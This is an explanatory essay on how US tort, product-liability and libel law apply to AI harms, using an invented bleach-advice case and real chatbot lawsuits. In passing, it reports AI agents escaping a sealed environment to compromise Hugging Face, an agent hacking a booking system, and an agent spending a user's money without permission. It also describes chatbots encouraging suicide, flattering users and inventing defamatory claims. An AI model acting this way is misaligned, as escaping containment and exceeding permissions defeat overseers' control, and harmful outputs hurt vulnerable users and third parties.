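# Whether one liability regime can serve both routine AI injuries and catastrophic AI harms

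## What is legal liability, and what would it mean to have one regime for all AI harms?

Legal liability is the obligation to answer in law for a harm, usually by paying the person who suffered it. When an AI system injures someone, liability rules determine whether the company that trained the model pays, the business that used it pays, or the victim bears the loss. The rules also affect how carefully developers test and release their models, because a developer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to spend money on preventing them.

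In the United States, most of the relevant law is tort law, the body of rules on wrongful injury. State judges developed it case by case, and legislatures have since amended it. *Introduction to Tort Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) gives it three purposes: compensating injured people, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. Arguments about AI are mostly about compensation and deterrence, and a policy can achieve one without the other. For example, a fund that promptly paid every victim out of general taxation would compensate them very well without deterring anyone from causing harm.

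### An invented case

Suppose a hardware chain puts a chatbot in its shopping app, and the chatbot runs on a model that an AI company trained. The AI company is the developer and the chain is the deployer. Ellis, a customer, has already poured an acid cleaner into a blocked drain when he asks the chatbot how to clear it. The chatbot tells him to add bleach. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and Ellis spends a week in the hospital. His medical bills and lost wages come to $60,000.

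Ellis would most likely sue for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. He has to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, which is rarely in doubt where carelessness can foreseeably cause physical injury. He also has to show that the defendant breached that duty, perhaps because nobody at the developer ever tested the model on questions about household chemicals. His injury must be of a kind that courts recognize, and lung damage is. If the bad advice had only cost him a sale, he would probably lose, because courts are reluctant to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, which matters a good deal for AI. Finally, he has to show that the breach caused the injury. This requires showing that he would not have been hurt without the breach, and the chain may reply that he had ignored the label on the bottle and was going to add bleach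 anyway. The connection must also be direct enough for the defendant to have reasonably anticipated the result.

If Ellis wins, he receives compensatory damages, which are meant to put him back where he was before the injury. They would cover the $60,000 and probably a further sum for pain and suffering. Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish or deter. A jury might award them if evidence showed that the developer's staff had reported the bleach answer months earlier and a manager had released the model anyway. Such awards are rare, and the Constitution and various statutes limit them.

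### How much care is enough

The best-known standard for reasonable care comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat if someone had been aboard to notice the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) treated the owner's duty as a function of the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent when B is less than P multiplied by L. The court concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

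In the drain example, a filter that stops the chatbot from recommending dangerous mixtures might cost $200,000 a year. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a severe poisoning each year without the filter, and the average loss is $3 million, P times L is $300,000. That is more than the filter costs, so leaving it out is negligent. If the average loss were $1 million, P times L would be only $100,000. Leaving the filter out would then be reasonable, and Ellis would have to pay his own hospital bill even though the chatbot's advice led to his injury. These calculations assume that the filter works perfectly. If it only halved the risk in the $3 million case, it would prevent $150,000 of expected harm a year at a cost of $200,000, and the developer could reasonably leave it out.

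The formula can also be applied to catastrophes. If there is a one-in-100,000 chance each year that a model helps someone cause a trillion dollars of damage, P times L is $10 million a year, and a developer that refuses a fully effective $5 million precaution is negligent. But the inputs are much less reliable than they are for routine injuries. Hospitals have treated many people who mixed bleach with acid, while there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate P. If the true probability is one in 1,000, the justified spending rises from $10 million to $1 billion, and a court would have little evidence for choosing between the two figures.

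### Liability without carelessness, and defective products

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. In the version of the case where the filter costs $200,000 and the expected harm is $100,000, a strictly liable developer would have to compensate Ellis but still would not buy the filter, because paying for the occasional poisoning is cheaper. So in the simplest setting, strict liability moves the loss from the victim to the company without changing the precautions taken. It may still change how much of the risky activity goes on. A chain that must pay for every poisoning might stop giving advice about drains.

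Courts traditionally reserve this rule for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in August 2026 that courts are unlikely under current law to extend it to AI makers, at least if they regard AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*).

Product liability makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product. It is only partly a form of strict liability, though primers often present it as one. American courts rely heavily on the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of judge-made law. The 1998 volume on product liability divides defects into those of manufacturing, design, and instructions or warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. A design is defective when a reasonable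 alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting it leaves the product not reasonably safe. A similar test applies to instructions and warnings. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) therefore told its clients that only manufacturing defects bring strict liability, while design and warning claims depend on reasonableness.

That matters for software because every copy of a model is normally the same. A corrupted file might count as a manufacturing defect, but Ellis's complaint is that the developer designed a chatbot without a chemical filter, or that the chain never told him not to rely on it. Either way, he has to argue about what would have been reasonable, much as in negligence. Some harms also involve no defect. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car that had nothing wrong with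 it. A model that accurately explains how to culture a pathogen may be a comparable case.

Whether an AI model is a product remains unsettled. Ketan Ramakrishnan concluded in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. He also defends negligence as the best foundation for the future, partly because product liability presupposes a sale or distribution. Product liability would therefore miss harm from a model that its developer uses only internally, or from a stolen copy.

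### Routine injuries, catastrophes and the line between them

Ellis suffered a routine AI injury, meaning a harm to one person or a limited group that a court can compensate. Such injuries range from minor to severe. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own), spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, and how Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's false statement about bereavement fares. Families have also sued over suicides that they attribute to chatbots. A catastrophic AI harm is a mass-casualty or billion-dollar event, such as an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid.

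The difference is partly one of purpose. In Ellis's case, it matters that the company wronged him and should make amends. Ramakrishnan thinks such ideas of justice between the parties are at the core of tort law, but finds it plausible that they matter little compared with prevention when the risk is enormous. After an engineered epidemic, many of the people owed compensation would be dead.

Advocates fall into two overlapping groups. One concentrates on present injuries and includes bereaved parents, child-safety and civil rights organizations, and plaintiffs' lawyers. Many of its members want to use or strengthen existing law on consumer protection, discrimination and defective products. The other concentrates on catastrophic risk and has put much of its effort into bills about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The two groups sometimes back the same legislation.

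Legislators who want special rules for catastrophes have to define where a catastrophe begins. Two bills in the Illinois General Assembly take different approaches to regulation. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would shield developers from some suits over "critical harm", and the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261) would impose planning and reporting duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a nearly identical definition in the frontier AI laws that Illinois, California and New York have passed. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, would create strict liability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) covers a draft that the AI developer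 Anthropic has circulated in Congress.

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Property damage | Which events count | Effect of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it | Developer escapes liability if it met set conditions |
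| Illinois SB 3261 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident involving weapons assistance, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or loss of control | Duties to plan for and report the risk |
| Enacted state laws, per Davis Wright Tremaine | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident, through similar routes | Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents |
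| Future of Life Institute model bill | 100 or more killed, or 500 or more substantially injured or ill | More than $1 billion, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | For deaths and injuries, one event or a 12-month total; for property, a 12-month total | Strict liability for the developer |
| Anthropic's draft, per Bloomberg | More than 50 killed or injured | More than $1 billion | An imminent risk of such harm | Government could block a model's release |

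The proposals use similar numbers for different purposes. At the hundredth death, a developer's exposure rises under the Future of Life Institute's bill but falls under SB 3444. That means a developer that met SB 3444's conditions and was careless but not reckless could face ordinary lawsuits over 99 deaths but none over 100. Anthropic's figures don't affect who pays. The proposals also count casualties differently. A poisoning that put 150 people in the hospital and killed none could pass the casualty line in either Illinois bill but would fall well short of the institute's 500.

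It is harder to decide whether harms that happen at different times should be counted together. The institute's bill adds up deaths over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so a hundred separate chatbot-linked suicides in one year could count as "catastrophic harm", even though each would ordinarily be considered a routine injury. SB 3261 and the enacted laws avoid this by requiring a single incident. SB 3444 has no such requirement and leaves open whether its hundred victims must be hurt in the same incident.

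Some events fit neither class. LawAI (2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the sealed environment in which the company was running them and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reports that an Australian user's agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get him into a full fitness class. Both episodes fell far short of fifty casualties. Yet a business that loses only revenue to such an intrusion may also struggle to recover in negligence, given the courts' attitude to economic loss, and would have to look to other law, such as computer-crime statutes. Such an incident may also be a near miss, in which limited harm shows that a much larger harm was possible. SB 3261 would partly address near misses by requiring a frontier developer to report a loss of control that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody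 was hurt. That reporting duty would not require the developer to pay compensation.

### What "one regime" could mean

People who call for a single liability regime, or object to one, may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean the same legal test, so that negligence, for example, governs both the harm to Ellis's lungs and an engineered epidemic. Ramakrishnan's position is close to this. The Future of Life Institute instead proposes two tests. In *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), it proposes to bring frontier models under ordinary product liability, and its catastrophe bill would add strict liability on top, leaving every existing claim in place.

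They may instead mean that the same party pays and the same procedure applies. Responsibility for Ellis's injury could fall on the developer, the hardware chain or both, and he would sue in an ordinary court. The institute's catastrophe bill would put the new strict liability on frontier developers alone. Haykel discusses no-fault schemes that would pay victims outside court, without deciding who was to blame. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only a state's attorney general can enforce the duties in the frontier laws that are in force or about to be, and victims have no right to sue under those laws.

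Or they may mean that the rules, whatever their form, push developers toward the same precautions. This is the central question, and answering the other two does not settle it. Different tests can lead to the same precaution, as when negligence and strict liability both justified buying the chemical filter when it cost less than the poisonings it prevented. A single test can also lead to precautions that help with only one kind of harm. The filter protects people like Ellis but does not stop a thief from copying the model, whereas a team that investigates every strange output might catch both a bad drain tip and the early signs of a much worse harm.

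Liability for routine injuries could make catastrophes harder to prevent. Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. If he is right, the rule that leads a developer to build the bleach filter also gives it a reason not to find out whether its model can help design a pathogen.

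## Can people injured by chatbots sue under product liability?

People injured by chatbots can bring product liability claims in American courts, and at least one judge has let such claims go forward. It is still unclear whether they can win, because that case settled before trial.

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, when he was 14. Ten months earlier he had downloaded Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented characters, and become attached to one modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took his mother's allegations as true, as courts do when deciding whether to dismiss a case before hearing evidence. Some of his conversations with the characters were sexual. He withdrew from his family, and a therapist who did not know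 about the app attributed his troubles to social media. His parents took his phone away, but he found it five days later and told the Daenerys character that he could come home to her. The reply encouraged him, and he took his own life moments later.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed an earlier chatbot model at Google, and Google rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The defendants replied that the app was a service rather than a product, that its output was protected speech, and that they owed Sewell no duty. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected those arguments for the time being and let most of the claims proceed.

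### The app and the words in it

Product liability developed around tangible goods, and courts have usually refused to extend it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. Ellis, the customer who added bleach to acid on a chatbot's advice, would face a similar problem if he sued only over the advice.

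Conway separated the app from the ideas it conveyed. She relied partly on a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The trial judge had treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how the app worked rather than any message in it. By the same reasoning, Conway treated Character.AI as a product insofar as Garcia complained about its design. Garcia alleged that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and that its characters stammered and appeared to type like humans. The remarks about sex and suicide were content, but the court reasoned that the design had made those conversations possible.

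Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called the distinction "completely nonsensical" in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thinks product liability should cover only physical goods. He argues that design choices are a form of expression, and that nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does. He also wrote that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks, so an app cannot be defective for lacking one. The Supreme Court weakened this last argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*).

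His objection to the line itself is harder to dismiss. A court can assess an age check without reading any conversation, because the check operates before the chatbot writes anything. But many of the later suits concern a tendency to flatter users. Engineers produce that tendency through training, which sounds like design, yet it appears only in the chatbot's text.

### Speech, and whose speech it is

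The First Amendment was the defendants' broadest argument, since it would have defeated every claim at once. AEI, a Washington think tank, recounts Character Technologies' contention that courts have consistently dismissed suits blaming media companies for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led minors to suicide or homicide. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" qualify. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind most chatbots.)

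In her view, speech has to be expressive. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about content moderation. When people write a rule for removing certain posts from a website, the software carries out their choice. Barrett thought it less clear that any human had chosen to express anything when people tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and leave it to determine what counts.

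Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong, because speech consists of stringing words together, though he would allow a court to ask who the speaker was. FIRE, a free-speech organization, argues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that AI output deserves the same protection as expression created with any other tool, and it urged the court to permit an immediate appeal. The case settled without an appeals court deciding the point. Conway had limited her conclusion to "this stage" of the litigation, so other developers can raise the argument again.

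Who counts as the speaker also matters under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what someone else has posted. The law does not protect a company for content it helped create, and a chatbot composes its own replies, so the defense fits chatbots poorly. A developer could still argue that the model only recombines its users' prompts and other people's writing. TNW (2026) reported that courts have rejected the defense for chatbots but named no ruling. The defendants in *Garcia* relied on the First Amendment instead.

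The two defenses are hard to combine, because a developer that claimed a chatbot's words as its own expression would struggle to attribute them to somebody else under Section 230. Goldman noticed that the defendants relied on their users' rights, and so avoided saying whether they had published anything themselves.

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies disclosed no terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Conway's order is therefore a trial judge's view of untested allegations, and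 no other court has to follow it.

### *Raine* and the search for a safer design

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his suicide coach, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that their claims include both strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn.

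The 1998 Restatement's test for a defective design depends on whether there was a reasonable alternative. The Raines allege that OpenAI already had ChatGPT block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, they can offer the existing blocking as the alternative and will not have to rely on an expert's description of a hypothetical system. They would still need to show that blocking would have helped. A chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide might cut off someone who was talking to it instead of acting, and it would be of little use to novelists or nurses. Proving a defect is also difficult because even developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that a chatbot may change after launch, which makes it harder to say what "the design" was.

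California law makes the plaintiff's task easier than the Restatement does. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A plaintiff can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Both routes require the court to accept first that ChatGPT is a product.

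OpenAI's answer to the Raines focuses on causation. In a November 2025 filing, the company argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT".

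Courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame anyone else for a suicide, which they tended to regard as the victim's own independent act. In Florida, a defendant ordinarily has a duty to prevent a suicide only after taking custody of the person, as a hospital does with a patient. Conway agreed that Character Technologies had no such control over Sewell, but she found a duty because the company had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and was in a position to control that risk. Under this reasoning, a suicide does not automatically excuse the developer, because it may be one of the dangers the developer should have guarded against.

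The family must still show that a different design would probably have kept the person alive. Earlier suicidal thoughts make that harder to prove, though they don't rule it out, since a chatbot could worsen an existing crisis. OpenAI can present the hundred referrals as evidence that its safeguards worked, while the Raines could reply that the system had detected the danger a hundred times and continued the conversation. The court will have the conversations themselves, since OpenAI (2025) confirmed that it had submitted the transcripts under seal.

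For a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must instead show that a warning would have prevented the injury. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers, and Judge Conway found this sufficient at the pleading stage. An adult who already understood the risk, or who never read the warnings provided, would probably lose.

More suits followed *Raine* in November 2025, when two legal organizations sued OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. They alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, or inclined to flatter and agree (Fortune, 2025). According to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, plaintiffs in four of the resulting cases also base negligence claims on California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging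 suicide. Those plaintiffs may have difficulty proving that any aid or encouragement was deliberate, because software wrote the words.

A San Francisco judge agreed in early 2026 to coordinate twelve of the suits, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Plaintiffs' lawyers filed four more suits in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said ChatGPT had persuaded his son that someone with his character was bound to suffer. KQED reported on December 1, 2026, that the families were still waiting for an answer about the developer's responsibility.

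Another pending California lawsuit looks more like the mushroom encyclopedia case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Their lawyers cannot easily blame the harm on a lack of age checks or on human mannerisms, because the alleged danger was the schedule itself. A court that followed Conway's distinction might have to decide whether a medical instruction is part of a product's design.

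### Suits by the states

State attorneys general can avoid some of these difficulties by suing over what a company told the public. Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit over a chatbot when it sued Character Technologies in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). In June Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint combines claims about product liability, deceptive trade practices and the collection of children's data, according to TNW's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the defendants of having "ignored internal and external safety warnings".

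On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company promoted ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the harms the states cite, from encouraging suicide and delusions to giving poor tax advice. The states also allege that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent. Florida has also sued, which brings the number of state courts hearing these suits to nine.

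A claim about misleading marketing does not depend on whether a chatbot is a product, and the First Amendment gives false advertising little protection. A state seeking civil penalties also does not usually have to prove that the deception caused a particular death. But penalties normally go to the state, so a successful suit could deter OpenAI without compensating any of the families. The states are following a strategy that has worked against social media companies. According to TNW, juries in New Mexico and California found Meta and Google liable in March 2026 over social media addiction in minors and awarded a combined $381 million.

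The suits also reach beyond routine injuries. The states cite the Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents, and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A consumer-protection suit may therefore become one of the first cases in which a court considers the kind of AI behavior that makes people worry about catastrophes.

### When the victim never used the chatbot

In August 2025, ChatGPT user Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026, a federal judge refused to let that state case delay a separate federal suit from Soelberg's estate. The ruling concerned overlap between the cases, not who was to blame, according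 to the Courthouse News article *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

People can sue over a product that someone else was using. Florida's highest court extended strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders decades ago, so a pedestrian can sue over a car's faulty brakes. But the Adams case also involves another person's decision to kill. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in video games and films as a product when plaintiffs blamed them for murders a young man committed. Adams's estate will have to persuade a court that a chatbot responding to one man's delusions differs from a film shown to everyone. The difference seems real to me, whatever its legal weight, because a film cannot adapt to a viewer's suspicion of his mother.

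The families of people killed or injured in a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that ChatGPT is defective and also that OpenAI was negligent in failing to tell the authorities about the shooter. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to the suits that Michigan Public (2026) described. Further suits in September alleged that officials responsible for public relations had overruled the safety team's recommendation to report the account. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputes this description of its decision-making.

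American law rarely requires anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime. California's best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable victim when a patient poses a serious danger. OpenAI is not a psychotherapist, and a threat against an unnamed group is harder to act on. Still, the alleged flag gives the Tumbler Ridge families evidence of what the company knew. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case on the grounds that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

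Victims can sometimes go to court before the most serious harm occurs. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, fearing that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The company had already suspended his account, and a San Francisco judge ordered it to keep the account locked for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

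Claims over mass-casualty misuse would raise the same questions about duty. Almost everyone harmed by a chatbot-assisted epidemic would be a stranger to the user, and a criminal's decision would come between the developer's conduct and the harm. A developer that had tested its model for help with pathogens could hardly call such misuse unforeseeable in general, but it could say that it had no way to identify this attacker among millions of users. It might also cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided terrorists by offering them the service it offered everyone. Conway distinguished that case in *Garcia* because Google had allegedly tailored its computing services to Character Technologies, but most people get access to a chatbot without such tailoring.

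If courts base the duty on what a company knows about a particular user, monitoring users will create legal obligations. A developer that reviewed few conversations could more often say that it had no warning.

### New Jersey's stricter rule

New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607, which three legislators introduced on October 5, 2026, would avoid the dispute over whether chatbots are products or services by classifying them as consumer products. It would require providers to "ensure that use of their chatbots does not cause injury to a user". Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, explains that providers could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care or had not distributed the chatbot directly. An injured user could sue for actual damages and legal fees, and violations of the bill's specific requirements could bring penalties of $5,000 each.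 One Assembly committee approved the bill on October 19, and it was before another in mid-November. It would still need to pass both chambers.

The text follows the People-First Chatbot model bill, drafted by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. EPIC told legislators that chatbots are almost entirely unregulated and that liability would force companies to design safer ones.

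Under A5607, Ellis would not have to show that a chemical filter was worth its cost. If he proved that the chatbot caused his injury, the hardware chain or the AI company would have to pay his hospital bill, even if the filter cost more than the poisonings it prevented. However, a state legislature could not remove a defense under the First Amendment or Section 230, because federal law prevails over state law.

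AI companies generally describe their chatbots as services, platforms or tools, and they also object to product liability on other grounds. Opponents of the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would also classify AI systems as products, argue that overregulation would stifle innovation and that uncertain liability would deter startups, according to UIC Law Library. In *Garcia*, Conway let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google supplied a component of Character.AI. Goldman warned more specifically about that case that developers may stop letting other companies use their models if they are strictly liable for whatever those companies build with them. A5607 raises the same concern because it reaches providers that never dealt with the injured user.

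I find the objection about startups less persuasive than the objection that a provider that paid for every injury would receive nothing for the people its chatbot had helped. It might respond by refusing medical or emotional conversations altogether. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, is milder. It would fine AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent specified harms, but would give them a defense if they had made reasonable efforts.

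A5607 sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, so its strictest rule would apply to a single poisoning, while the Future of Life Institute's bill reserves strict liability for catastrophes. But the duty in A5607 covers injury "to a user", which may exclude Suzanne Adams, the Tumbler Ridge victims and nearly everyone who would be hurt in an engineered epidemic.

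## What law covers defamation and discrimination by AI?

Defamation by an AI system falls under state libel law, and discrimination falls under civil rights statutes, which mostly predate personal computers. The victims have often never used the system that harmed them. They also usually have no physical injury or illness, so the product liability claims that families have brought against chatbot companies would do little to help them.

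### An accusation that nobody believed

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers gun rights, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had filed. The chatbot replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had no part in the suit, which had nothing to do with embezzlement. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for libel, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for the company without a trial. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) collects this case and others.

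The court held first that the accusation was not defamatory in context. A statement is libelous only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, the chatbot had responded that it could not open the link Riehl gave it, and Riehl did not believe the answer. Walters also conceded that he had lost nothing. Georgia law barred him from claiming punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

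The court's findings on fault matter more for other developers. At common law, a careful publisher could still lose a libel case. In *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), an English newspaper ran a sketch about a churchwarden named Artemus Jones who kept company with a woman who was not his wife. The paper said it had invented him. A barrister named Artemus Jones sued and won because readers thought the sketch was about him. Something similar happens when a language model attaches an invented crime to a real name.

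The US Supreme Court ended that form of strict liability in stages. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended the requirement to other public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it held that even private individuals must prove some fault, usually negligence. It reasoned that some error is inevitable in public debate, and that publishers who had to guarantee every fact would withhold many true ones. A legislature therefore could not simply extend New Jersey's proposed no-fault chatbot rule to libel. The Court has not settled whether the same limit applies to statements of purely private concern.

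The limit exists to protect speech, so a plaintiff could cite Judge Conway's doubts in *Garcia* about whether chatbot output is speech to argue that the older, stricter rule should apply. The Georgia court, however, applied the usual constitutional standards to ChatGPT.

Under those standards Walters was a public figure, and he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the accusation or doubted it. The court added that he would have lost even under a negligence standard. He argued that it was careless to release a system known to make things up, but the court thought this would make a developer liable for every error, however hard it had worked to prevent them. He had also not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently, so the court had no precaution whose cost it could weigh. Ellis, the customer poisoned by a drain-cleaning tip, could point to a chemical filter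 and its price.

### Customers who did believe it

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger case because it says it lost business because of the falsehood. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were canceling contracts. Some customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The state had never sued Wolf River. The company sued Google in March 2025.

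Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge held that it had acted too late, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The case went back to a Minnesota state court with fault still undecided. If that court treats Wolf River as a private company rather than a public figure, Wolf River may need to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses.

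Wolf River's case would also test how far disclaimers protect a developer. A warning that answers may be wrong helps to show that readers should not have taken an answer as fact, and in *Walters* the only reader had not. The warning is less convincing as a defense when customers allegedly read the answer and canceled. In 2026, a Munich court rejected Google's argument that users of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the judges considered the overview a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign of being unreliable. The overview had organized material from several sources under its own headings, including one on the "characteristics of the alleged fraud scheme", according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The court ordered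 Google to stop spreading the claims, and Google said it would appeal. German law does not require fault for such an order, so the ruling is a poor guide to whether an American plaintiff could obtain damages.

Complaining to the developer can help a plaintiff prove fault, because the company then knows about the error. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence and kept making false claims about him long after he told Google they were wrong. A federal judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). In July, the Delaware Superior Court had refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Volokh and Bambauer point out in *Can AI Libel You?* that Delaware's rules make it unusually easy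 to survive a motion to dismiss.

These rules give developers a good reason to correct falsehoods that people report, but much less reason to reduce fabrication in general, because a plaintiff would have to show that the developer unreasonably ignored an affordable way to do so. Suits are also rare. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who keeps a running list for Reason's *Large Libel Models*, had counted only nine claims in American courts when he wrote about two of the newer ones.

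### The applicant and the screening tool

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's personnel software, and every one rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

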